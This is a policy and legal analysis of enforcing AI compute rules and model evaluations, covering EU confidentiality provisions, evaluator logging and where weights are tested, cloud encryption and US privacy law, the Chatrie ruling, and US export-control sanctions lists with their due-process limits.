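xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is testing these arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law has no exception for trade secrets, as the research group LawAI notes. xAI says it must share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An inspection law should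 be easier to defend, since inspectors don't have to publish what they find.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete data once they no longer need it.

Article 9 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 adds a procedure for documents obtained for formal proceedings. The Commission may require a company to identify its secrets, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it has redacted. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another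 week before disclosing the secret, which leaves the company just enough time to ask the EU's courts for an emergency order.

The most likely readers of the file are outside lawyers and experts for a company under investigation, who need it to prepare the company's defence. The Commission can require them to read documents at its offices. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence.

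Under the same article, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this kind of access. A company that cooperates early may therefore have less control over its secrets than one that waits for a formal demand, which could discourage early cooperation.

### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission can have a developer's logs switched off during an evaluation because a developer who could read the evaluators' questions might block them or train the model to answer them well. Later tests would then measure how well the developer had prepared the model, and might miss the danger.

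CCIA Europe objected that companies need these logs to detect intruders. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and data protection or financial regulators may also require logs. The association proposed leaving the logs on and protecting the tests with confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments.

This is a serious objection, especially if the evaluators have access to weights. A thief would want an unlogged connection to a frontier model, and a thief who had stolen an evaluator's password would look like the evaluator.

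The final text only partly answers the objection. The Commission may have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer could argue that this allows the Commission to disable the record of questions and answers, but not the record of who connected, when, and how much data left the building. But the regulation doesn't expressly make that distinction, require the Commission to keep its own log, or explain how a developer should meet its cybersecurity duty while logging is disabled.

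Recording how much data leaves the building can help protect model weights, because stealing them requires moving far more data than testing does. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes. If evaluators ask 10,000 questions and each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the answers total roughly 80 megabytes of text. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, the evaluators could collect all their answers in one day, while a thief would need about 2,000 days to copy the weights, or 500 days if they were compressed to a quarter of their size. The developer could enforce the limit without reading the evaluators' questions.

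The limit works less well for tests that examine a model's internal calculations, because these tests produce far more data. For them, evaluators could run their analysis next to the model and take away only the results. The developer's system could record questions and answers in an encrypted log, and only the Commission or a neutral third party would hold the key. Investigators could open the log if somebody later suspected a theft.

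CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to verify outside experts' security and make them delete what they had received. Under the final rules, the Commission must assess an expert's access to security protocols before appointing them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. The duties in Article 78, including deletion, apply to experts too. But the rules set no minimum security standard. They don't stop one expert from testing competing developers' models, although the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous year.

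### Where to test the weights

The Commission can demand access to weights, but the regulation doesn't specify where the testing should happen.

| Where the model runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's premises | Nobody makes another copy | The developer controls the machines, so it might watch the tests or substitute a safer model |
| A secure room with a temporary copy | The developer can't watch the tests | The weights have to travel, and somebody has to buy and guard the computers |
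| A permanent copy held by the state | Officials can test again at any time, including after an incident | Thieves have a second target for as long as the copy exists |

The equipment for a secure room is affordable. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so four standard eight-chip servers could run the model slowly. At $30,000 a chip, their chips would cost just under $1 million. Protecting the room is harder. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good commercial cloud security was almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. A government that held copies of several companies' models would be an even more attractive target than any one of those companies.

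Testing on the developer's premises is probably the best default, with the evaluators using their own computer to send the questions. They can detect a substituted model by comparing a *hash* of its weights (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) with the hash of the model in public use. They would also need to confirm that the hashed file is the one answering the questions. If there is evidence that the developer has cheated, a secure room is worth the extra risk. The case for a permanent state copy is weakest, because officials can usually require the developer to preserve a model they need to retest.

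A compute inspector rarely needs a model's weights. The main exception is when the inspector reruns part of the training and compares the result with the developer's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The inspector could bring trusted chips into the developer's building, run the comparison there and leave the drives behind.

### Encryption and the cloud

A compute provider may be unable to show an inspector what its customers are doing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). They also offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware hides data from the provider even while processing it. If a law required providers to report what a customer was training, they might have to build a way around their own protections. Lu argues that this would revive the dispute over encryption backdoors, which became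 prominent in 2016 when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the courts never settled the question.

Lu argues that, under the Fourth Amendment, customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. A private company may search its own systems without a warrant, but it becomes an agent of the government if it searches mainly because officials want it to. Courts have mostly allowed companies to scan for images of child sexual abuse, partly because federal law requires them to report what they find but not to look for it. A provider would have trouble claiming its own business reason for inspecting training data if it began only because a new law required it.

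Lu argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software is compelled speech under the First Amendment, because code can express ideas and a backdoor would contradict the provider's promises to customers. This argument is less convincing, because courts distinguish expressive code from code that merely does a job, and a decryption tool that nobody publishes looks like the second kind. Federal law has also required telephone companies since 1994 to build equipment that allows lawful police wiretaps. But the companies don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and have the means to undo it. The same limit would be sensible for compute providers.

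Lu accepts that the government can probably require providers to report facts such as chip-hours and the time of a training run. A requirement to say whether a customer's model could be useful to criminals is more doubtful, because the answer is an opinion that the provider may have no way to form.

A regulator can avoid most of this dispute by going to the customer that rents the chips. The customer has the keys and the logs, and it can't refuse a valid demand for business records just because they are incriminating. The regulator can then use the provider's records to check whether what the customer says is plausible.

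### Customers' prompts and the ruling in *Chatrie*

When chips run a chatbot, the most private data on them may be users' prompts. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that store or process data for the public may give the government. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and a model's answers are "contents" of communications, so officials need a warrant to get them. Federal agents have obtained warrants for prompts to ChatGPT and Grok, which suggests that the government agrees, but Pfefferkorn admits that the application for the OpenAI warrant may just have reused standard wording.

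Such a warrant follows criminal procedure and requires probable cause. The administrative warrant that lets an inspector into a datacentre without suspicion would therefore not entitle them to read prompts there.

The Act also restricts access to some records that contain no messages. Officials can subpoena a customer's name, payment details, session times and the type of service used. They generally need a warrant, the customer's consent or a court order connected with a criminal investigation to get other usage records, which probably include detailed readings of a customer's power use or chip activity. If so, a civil regulator could get the customer's bill but not the readings that distinguish training from inference, so a compute law should expressly authorise providers to hand over those readings.

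The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthens the protection of customers' content. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the scene. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine for a closer look, then got the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June the Court ruled six to three that obtaining his records was a search, even though they covered only two hours.

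The government had relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. The majority refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records. It compared them to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That reasoning supports Lu's argument, made a year earlier, that encrypted cloud data deserves similar protection.

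But the Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. It did not rule on compute records, and it distinguished location data from the phone numbers and bank records in its older cases. A company's bill for chip-hours is much more like a bank record than a map of somebody's movements. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, so even billing records may be less accessible in future.

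### Are totals enough?

Supporters of compute rules often reply that a regulator needs totals and metadata (information about a job, such as its length and size) but not the job's content. This is largely right for a rule about the amount of compute, since records providers already keep can probably reveal a large training run. Heim and colleagues add that customers would find it hard to falsify billing data, and that providers also collect power and network readings for maintenance.

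Inspectors need more than metadata when the rule depends on what kind of model the developer trained. The 2023 US executive order, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and an inspector can't tell from a power reading whether a model was trained on DNA or English text.

Compute totals also protect customers better than they protect developers. A hospital's chip-hours don't reveal any patient's diagnosis, but a competitor who saw that a developer had just used 20,000 chips for two months could guess the size of the developer's next model and perhaps its release date. Regulators should therefore treat these totals as trade secrets even if no privacy law covers them.

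Confidential computing now prevents a provider from seeing a customer's work. Heim and colleagues think that, with more development, it could also let the customer prove a fact about a job without revealing anything else. That proof might be better evidence for an inspector than the provider's own records.

### One suspect among 101 tenants

Suppose a cloud company owns the 50,000-chip Texas site. One tenant rents 20,000 chips and says it uses them for inference. A hundred others, including hospitals and banks, rent about 300 each. The law requires companies to declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A meter on the building's power supply suggests that somebody is training a model, though nobody has declared a training run.

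The inspector could first ask the provider for a list that identifies tenants by number instead of name and shows how many chips each rented and for how long. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 20,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, while 300 would take more than two and a half years. The list alone is therefore almost enough to clear the hundred small tenants.

It isn't quite enough, because 17 of them working together could pass the threshold within 60 days. The provider should therefore also report whether any accounts share an owner or a source of payment, and whether their servers exchange unusually heavy traffic. If there are none of these links, the inspector has no reason to learn who the customers are.

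For the large tenant, the inspector would next get power, network and chip-activity readings. If these indicate training, a judge could allow the inspector to demand logs and checkpoints from the tenant. The warrant should set the criteria for each step in advance. In *Chatrie*, the police chose whom to examine more closely, and Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled those steps unconstitutional because no judge supervised them. The police first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted.

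| Information | May the inspector see it? | May the inspector copy it? | How long may the agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours for each numbered tenant | Yes | Yes | Until it has cleared the small tenants, then only their combined total |
| Names and payment details of small tenants | Only if their accounts appear linked | Only for linked accounts | Until it rules out a common project |
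| The large tenant's power, network and chip readings | Yes | Yes | Until the case and any appeal end |
| The large tenant's job logs | With a judge's approval | Yes | Until the case and any appeal end |
| The large tenant's checkpoints | With a judge's approval | Only in a sealed copy at the site | It never removes them; the sealed copy is destroyed when the case ends |
| Anyone's prompts, or other tenants' code and data | No | No | Not at all |

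The provider's staff could cover other customers' labels and screens and take the inspector along an agreed route, similar to managed access in chemical weapons inspections. The inspector shouldn't remove storage drives, because cloud providers often keep several customers' data on the same one. The provider can export the suspect's files instead. For the same reason, any seal should cover only the suspect's servers. If the suspect has encrypted everything and refuses to give up the keys, the suspect should face the penalty. The provider shouldn't have to break encryption that also protects other customers, such as hospitals.

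Someone outside the inspection team has to check that it kept to these limits. Within a few days, the inspectors could give the judge a list of every record they opened or copied. The provider would keep its own log of their requests, and an independent auditor, such as the agency's inspector general, would compare the two and confirm the deletions. Any small tenant whose name the inspectors learned should be notified once doing so can no longer harm the case. In the EU, the European Data Protection Supervisor could check how the Commission handled personal data, and the Court of Justice could review whether the Commission's demands were lawful. None of these bodies could do much without a record of what the inspectors did, so the Commission should have to keep its own record even when it has a developer switch off its logs.

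## Who can be put on a sanctions list, and by what test?

Neither the United States nor the European Union keeps a sanctions list for companies that break AI compute rules. To designate such a company, a government would have to use a list created for another purpose and show that the company met that list's criteria. The US Commerce Department's Entity List is the easiest to use because it requires only a significant risk of harmful conduct, but it can't include American companies.

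| List | Legal basis | Who qualifies | Who decides | Evidence needed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign parties whose activities threaten US security or foreign policy, or might | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts | Sellers need a licence, which Commerce usually refuses |
| Treasury's blocking list | International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an executive order | Anyone who meets the criteria in the order | Treasury, after consulting other departments | Reason to believe; courts look for substantial evidence | Frozen property; Americans may not deal with the company |
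| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act | Companies with specified ties to China's military or defence industry that operate in the US | The Defense Department | None stated; courts look for substantial evidence | Loss of defence contracts |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Federal procurement law | Suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems | The head of the agency | A risk assessment and written findings | Exclusion from certain government contracts |
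| EU sanctions | EU treaties and a regulation for each regime | Anyone who meets that regime's criteria | The Council, normally by unanimity | A sufficiently solid factual basis | Frozen assets; nobody in the EU may provide funds |

### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). A rule from BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to the research firm Kharon.

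BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the current test. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs to stop somebody in the street. That is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for a criminal search warrant. If the phrase means roughly the same here, a false delivery address and a buyer who can't say where its servers are might be enough.

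The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing, including support for terrorism, obstruction of an end-use check and conduct that risks a breach of the export rules. The examples aren't exhaustive, so Commerce could probably list a foreign developer for exceeding a compute cap if it had facts showing that the training run threatened US interests, even though a large run is not an export offence. It couldn't list the company in Texas, because the regulation excludes US persons. That exclusion doesn't protect a subsidiary incorporated abroad, even if its parent is American.

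BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, whose other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these departments can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a company to the list, but removal requires a unanimous vote.

This difference matters a lot. Suppose four departments vote independently, each with a 70% chance of favouring a change. A proposal to add a company would pass 65% of the time, and a proposal to remove one only 24%. In practice the departments talk to each other, so these numbers are only an illustration.

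A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president. The company can't. It can ask the committee in writing to remove it from the list, but the answer is the Commerce Department's final decision. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, which seems low for a company that has to guess what evidence the government has. BIS can also add a company without notice, so the company gets no chance to respond before it is listed.

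Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Often the requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including some foreign goods made with American technology. The committee can choose a milder requirement, such as licences for advanced chips alone. But a listing doesn't take away chips the company already has, or stop Americans from buying its services. A developer that already had a complete cluster when Commerce listed it could still finish a forbidden training run.

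### Why the other lists fit compute breaches badly

Treasury's blocking list is much harsher. A compute provider on it would lose access to its American bank accounts, and its American customers would have to stop using it unless Treasury licensed them to continue. Before Treasury can use the list, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and set the criteria for listing in an executive order. The existing order on cyberattacks might cover a foreign group that hacked a developer and stole its model weights, but it wouldn't cover a company that had only trained too large a model. To list that company, the president would have to issue a new order or amend an existing one.

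The Pentagon lists companies based on their ties to the Chinese state, so breaking a compute rule would be neither necessary nor sufficient for listing. Reuters' *Pentagon adds companies to Chinese military list, US official says* (2024) described the main consequence of listing as reputational, although Taipei Times (2024) noted that it also restricted access to some defence contracts. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with listed companies. It added Alibaba to the list that month, according to 观察者网's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), and Alibaba has since won an early court ruling on related limits on lobbying.

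A supply-chain-risk designation can apply to an American company. The Pentagon used one against Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute about military uses of Anthropic's models, and the company has challenged it in court. The legal test concerns sabotaging government systems or spying on them. Hiding a training run from a civilian regulator doesn't meet that test by itself, but an agency might argue that a supplier who lies about its models can't be trusted with sensitive work.

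In the EU, the AI Office can fine a developer but can't put it on a sanctions list. The Council, which represents the member states, would have to do that, and one government could normally block the decision. The EU's cyber sanctions apply to people and companies responsible for serious cyberattacks from outside the Union, and no EU regime covers excessive training compute. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a listing needs a sufficiently solid factual basis, which the authorities have to establish if the listed person objects.

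### When a failed visit leads to a listing

Commerce's export lists attach a consequence to a failed inspection, a feature that a compute regulator would want to copy. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer before a sale to see whether the buyer is genuine, or afterwards to confirm where the goods are.

If the company obstructs the check, Commerce can propose it for the Entity List. The company needn't have refused outright, since § 744.11 also covers giving false information and stalling that makes the check useless. But its conduct must be connected to the check's failure.

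Commerce also has a milder Unverified List for companies whose legitimacy it can't confirm. Under eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, BIS may add a company if the company can't account for the goods, if officials can't find it, or if its government stops them from visiting. Sellers can then no longer use licence exceptions to ship to that company. For goods that don't need a licence, they must get a signed statement from the buyer declaring the end use and agreeing to checks on transactions from the past five years. A company leaves the list once BIS has completed a check.

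For years, a company whose government refused a check usually went no further than the Unverified List. In a 2013 rule, BIS wrote that there might be no basis for adding a company to the Entity List if the company's own conduct hadn't prevented the check. BIS reversed this position in October 2022. A new policy memorandum, summarised in the trade newsletter WTTL (2022), called for adding a company to the Unverified List if its government had prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days without cooperation, officials would start moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also amended § 744.11 to say that a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control.

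Export Compliance Daily (2022) quotes Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, as saying the aim was to prevent diversion of US technology. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC was one of the first companies affected. BIS added it to the Unverified List on 7 October 2022. Commerce moved YMTC to the Entity List that December, although the reason it gave was the risk that the company would supply Huawei and Hikvision.

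### A provider whose government says no

Suppose a foreign compute provider has 20,000 Nvidia H100s and would admit inspectors, but its government doesn't answer the American request. The case proceeds as follows if officials act on the first day the policy allows.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | BIS asks the government to arrange a visit | None |
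| 12 March | BIS adds the provider to the Unverified List | Suppliers lose licence exceptions and need signed statements |
| 11 May | BIS proposes the provider for the Entity List | None yet |
| 10 June | Last day for the committee to vote, unless all members agree to wait | If a majority agrees, suppliers need licences, which officials may presume they should refuse |

The Unverified List would add little to the restrictions on advanced chips that already need a licence. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. The Unverified List would affect the provider mainly when it orders ordinary servers and spare parts.

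The whole process takes 150 days. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 20,000 H100s would pass 10^26 FLOP on the 147th day. The two 60-day steps are therefore too slow to stop such a training run, though they might deter a government that wants its companies to keep buying American chips.

Listing a company because its government doesn't respond seems unfair to the company. The best justification is that listing is meant to prevent harm, and chips can reach a smuggler whether or not the provider is to blame. If a government's refusal had no consequences, it could protect a smuggler by ignoring letters from the US government. Some evidence suggests the pressure works. An official told Export Compliance Daily that the 2022 policy had continued to improve Chinese cooperation with checks. But the official's agency has an interest in saying so, and better cooperation with visits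 doesn't prove that less technology was diverted.

The policy treats honest and dishonest providers the same, which reduces the incentive to be honest. A provider that has admitted inspectors and supplied every serial number may end up on the same list as one that sold its chips to a smuggler, and customers and banks will probably not read the explanation of why each provider was listed.

The regulations already contain most of a fairer solution. When a government won't cooperate, BIS may accept other proof that a company on the Unverified List is legitimate. For a compute provider, this could be location signals from the chips, a video inspection of chips chosen at random by serial number, or a visit by an auditor its government will admit. If the provider offers such proof, the committee could limit the licence requirement to new AI chips and consider applications case by case. If national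 law forbids the provider to share even that information, the restriction on new chips is probably still justified, but the committee should state in its published reasons that the government, rather than the company, prevented the check.

### AI companies on the lists in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Commerce listed Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, saying the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. It added about 80 more entities in March, according to Reuters' *America adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist*, including six subsidiaries of the cloud company Inspur for contributing to military supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Commerce also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for developing models and chips for military use, and several companies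 for supplying Sugon, a supercomputer maker already on the list.

These reasons concern what the computing was for and who received the hardware, not how many operations a company used to train a model.

The most relevant case for compute enforcement is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had been a major customer of Nvidia. Commerce and the Department of Justice described the case in a joint statement (2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

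Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reports that lawmakers were asking why it had taken so long. A low standard of proof evidently doesn't guarantee a quick listing. Officials may have delayed to protect the criminal case, but the joint statement doesn't explain the timing. The listing was still useful after Nvidia's decision, because Nvidia could stop only its own sales, while the Entity List restricts every seller of goods covered by US export rules.

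The rule requires a licence for all such goods, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the stated reason is a "significant risk" of diversion, and that the rule contains no statement that any diversion happened. Bot Mutiny also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", saying Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Liang reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. If Commerce listed Apex because of that pledge, the listing could be lawful even if Alibaba's denial is true, because the test includes the risk of future involvement. It would also mean that a company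 can be listed partly for its financial dealings with a suspect, even if nobody has shown that it handled a smuggled chip.

Approval by the committee doesn't guarantee a listing either. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Supplement 5 gives the committee 30 days to vote but sets no deadline for publishing the result.

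American developers accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. None of the published listings described here gives this as a reason. Commerce might be able to list a company for distillation on the foreign-policy ground, but it would need specific facts linking the copied answers to that company, and most of those facts would be in the American developer's logs.

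### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, a listing applies to the companies it names, not automatically to their subsidiaries. Commerce therefore had to name Megaspeed's Malaysian and Thai companies separately. If the owners registered a new company the next day, that company would not be on the list. BIS can warn exporters that a particular buyer is a front for a listed company, but only after identifying it as one.

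BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so the restrictions would apply to a datacentre operator owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. An operator would also be covered if a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of the operator, even though the listed company's economic share was only 25%. Treasury applies a similar rule to its blocking list.

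The restrictions don't pass upwards. A company that Apex owned would be covered, but Alibaba would not be covered merely because it owns Apex.

The Affiliates Rule has been suspended for most of its existence. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China has its own "unreliable entity list" and added 11 American entities to it in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China suspended measures against certain US entities for another two months from 10 November 2026. The two suspensions end at about the same time, which suggests that both governments are using their lists to bargain. Unless BIS extends its suspension again, the rule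 will return in January 2027.

The rule would help moderately against shell companies. BIS would not have to find every subsidiary, and exporters would have to investigate who owns their customers. But a smuggler could sell a 51% stake to a friend, or hold the shares through somebody whose name isn't on any register. The rule could also restrict an honest subsidiary of a listed company. The stayed text would let that subsidiary ask for an exclusion, but it would already be under the restrictions when it applied.

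### The case for broad criteria, and for narrow ones

Shell companies are the main reason to keep the criteria broad. Someone can register a new company within days and move an order to it, so a regulator that had to prove that each one had diverted chips would always be behind. Some of the evidence may also come from intelligence sources that the government can't reveal in a public case. And once chips reach a hostile country, no penalty will bring them back, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

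Criminal prosecution can handle some cases where proof is available. The joint statement on Megaspeed says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But prosecutors have to identify and usually arrest someone, which is difficult when the buyers and goods are abroad.

The first argument for narrow criteria is that broad ones could put many innocent companies on the list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 foreign compute providers divert chips, and a warning sign, such as a suspicious payment, appears at 90% of the guilty providers and 5% of the innocent ones. Relying on that sign alone would flag 9 guilty providers and about 50 innocent ones, so only 15% of those flagged would be guilty. Requiring a second, independent sign that is equally accurate would flag about 8 guilty providers and 2 or 3 innocent ones. That would raise the guilty share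 to about 77% but miss roughly one more guilty provider. Nobody knows the real error rates, but guilty companies are probably a small minority, which makes even a fairly good test unreliable.

A mistaken listing can seriously harm a provider's customers. If a listed provider rents chips to hospitals as well as to a suspected smuggler, the machines the hospitals use will keep running for a while, but the provider may be unable to get spare parts or software updates. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, when several listed companies share it or BIS doesn't know who is there. Listing a datacentre's address would affect every company that uses it, including tenants whose records an inspector would have no reason to open.

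Broad criteria also make it easier for officials to use the list politically. In the DeepSeek decision and the suspension of the ownership rule, officials held back for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. The same discretion would let them list a company to gain an advantage in trade talks. Foreign buyers who can't tell which behaviour will keep them off the list have less reason to cooperate with inspectors and more reason to buy chips elsewhere.

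The arguments for speed mostly support a temporary stop on deliveries, while the arguments about error and politics mostly concern listings that last for years. A broad test would therefore make sense for temporary stops, and a narrow one for long-term listings. Commerce already has a similar tool, the temporary denial order, which can cut off a company's exports for up to 180 days to prevent an imminent violation. Officials then have to justify any renewal.

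### What a test for compute breaches would have to specify

The *conduct* that justifies designation has to be defined more specifically than "a threat to national security". Suitable grounds would include training above a legal cap, reporting a false compute total, hiding chips or a datacentre, and obstructing an inspection. The law also has to specify how number format affects the count of operations. A compute estimate whose range spans the cap wouldn't prove a breach, but it could justify demanding the logs, and refusing to provide them could then be a ground for designation.

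*Knowledge* matters most for companies other than the developer, because a developer can hardly train a frontier model by accident. A compute provider might not know what its customer is doing, especially if the customer encrypts its work. Before imposing a lasting designation, the government should have to show that the provider knew about the breach or ignored clear warnings, such as several accounts with one owner whose combined use passed the threshold. A temporary stop on chip deliveries needn't depend on knowledge, because it is meant to keep more chips from reaching the project.

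"Specific and articulable facts" would be enough evidence for the temporary stop. A longer designation should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and an employee's testimony, and a finding that the breach more likely than not occurred. Two reports based on the same tip would count as one. The government could give secret evidence to a judge or a cleared lawyer, but it should publish enough of its reasons for the company to know which site and period are in dispute.

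Sanctions could automatically cover affiliates in which the company owns 50% or more, as under Treasury's rule. To designate other affiliates, the government should need evidence that they share chips, staff or money with the project. A lender that took servers as security before anyone suspected a breach shouldn't be designated for that alone. Ordinary customers should get time to move their work elsewhere.

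Compute designations should be limited in duration, unlike Entity listings, which have no expiry date. BIS says the committee reviews the list every year, but a company stays on it unless somebody proposes a change and every department agrees. A compute designation could instead lapse after a year unless a majority voted to renew it on current evidence, so officials would have to defend keeping a company on the list.

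To get off the list, a company needs to know what it has to do. Removal from the Entity List depends on whether the company has stopped the harmful activity and is unlikely to resume it, which leaves a lot to the committee's judgement. The process can be quick when the government wants it to be. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that BIS let the electronics distributor Arrow resume normal business ten days after the company took action. In a compute case, the company could be required to admit inspectors, account for every chip and accept sealed meters for a set period, with a decision due within 30 days of the last step.

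A company that has already finished a forbidden run is a harder case because it still has the model. Taking it off the list for good behaviour would let it keep the model it broke the law to get. The government could require it to delete the weights or put them under seal, but an inspector can't confirm that no copy exists elsewhere. The designation might then have to continue, at least for new chips, until anyone can lawfully obtain a model at least as capable.

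## How can a sanctioned company contest its designation?

A fair procedure gives a company notice that the government plans to list it, the reasons and evidence for the listing, a chance to respond, and a ruling from an independent judge. Most sanctions lists provide some of these safeguards, but usually only after the listing takes effect, and the Entity List provides the least protection.

| List | Before the listing | After the listing | What a judge examines |
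|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Nothing | A short published reason; a written request for removal | Constitutional claims and extreme legal errors |
| Treasury's blocking list | Usually nothing | Unclassified evidence; a written request to reconsider | Whether substantial evidence supports the listing; constitutional claims |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, under an August 2026 ruling | Published reasons | The same |
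| Supply-chain-risk designation under section 4713 | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent | A chance to seek reconsideration | Whether the decision was lawful and reasonable |
| EU sanctions | Nothing for a first listing; new evidence before a renewal | Reasons, evidence on request and a chance to comment | Whether the authorities can prove at least one sufficient reason |

None of them guarantees an oral hearing before the listing. In the United States, the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much procedure the Constitution requires. A court considers what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether extra steps would prevent it, and how much those steps would burden the government.

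### Who can claim due process?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process of law. Companies count as persons, but many foreign ones can't use the protection. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most of these cases, held in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (1999) that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. Two years later, in a case known as *NCRI*, it let a related group claim due process because the group had an office in Washington and said it had an interest in an American bank account.

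A Singaporean compute provider whose datacentres are all in Asia would therefore probably have no due process claim, even if an American company made all its chips. An American office or subsidiary would help its case. This is unfortunate because the Entity List is aimed at foreign companies, and those with the fewest American ties have the weakest grounds for contesting it.

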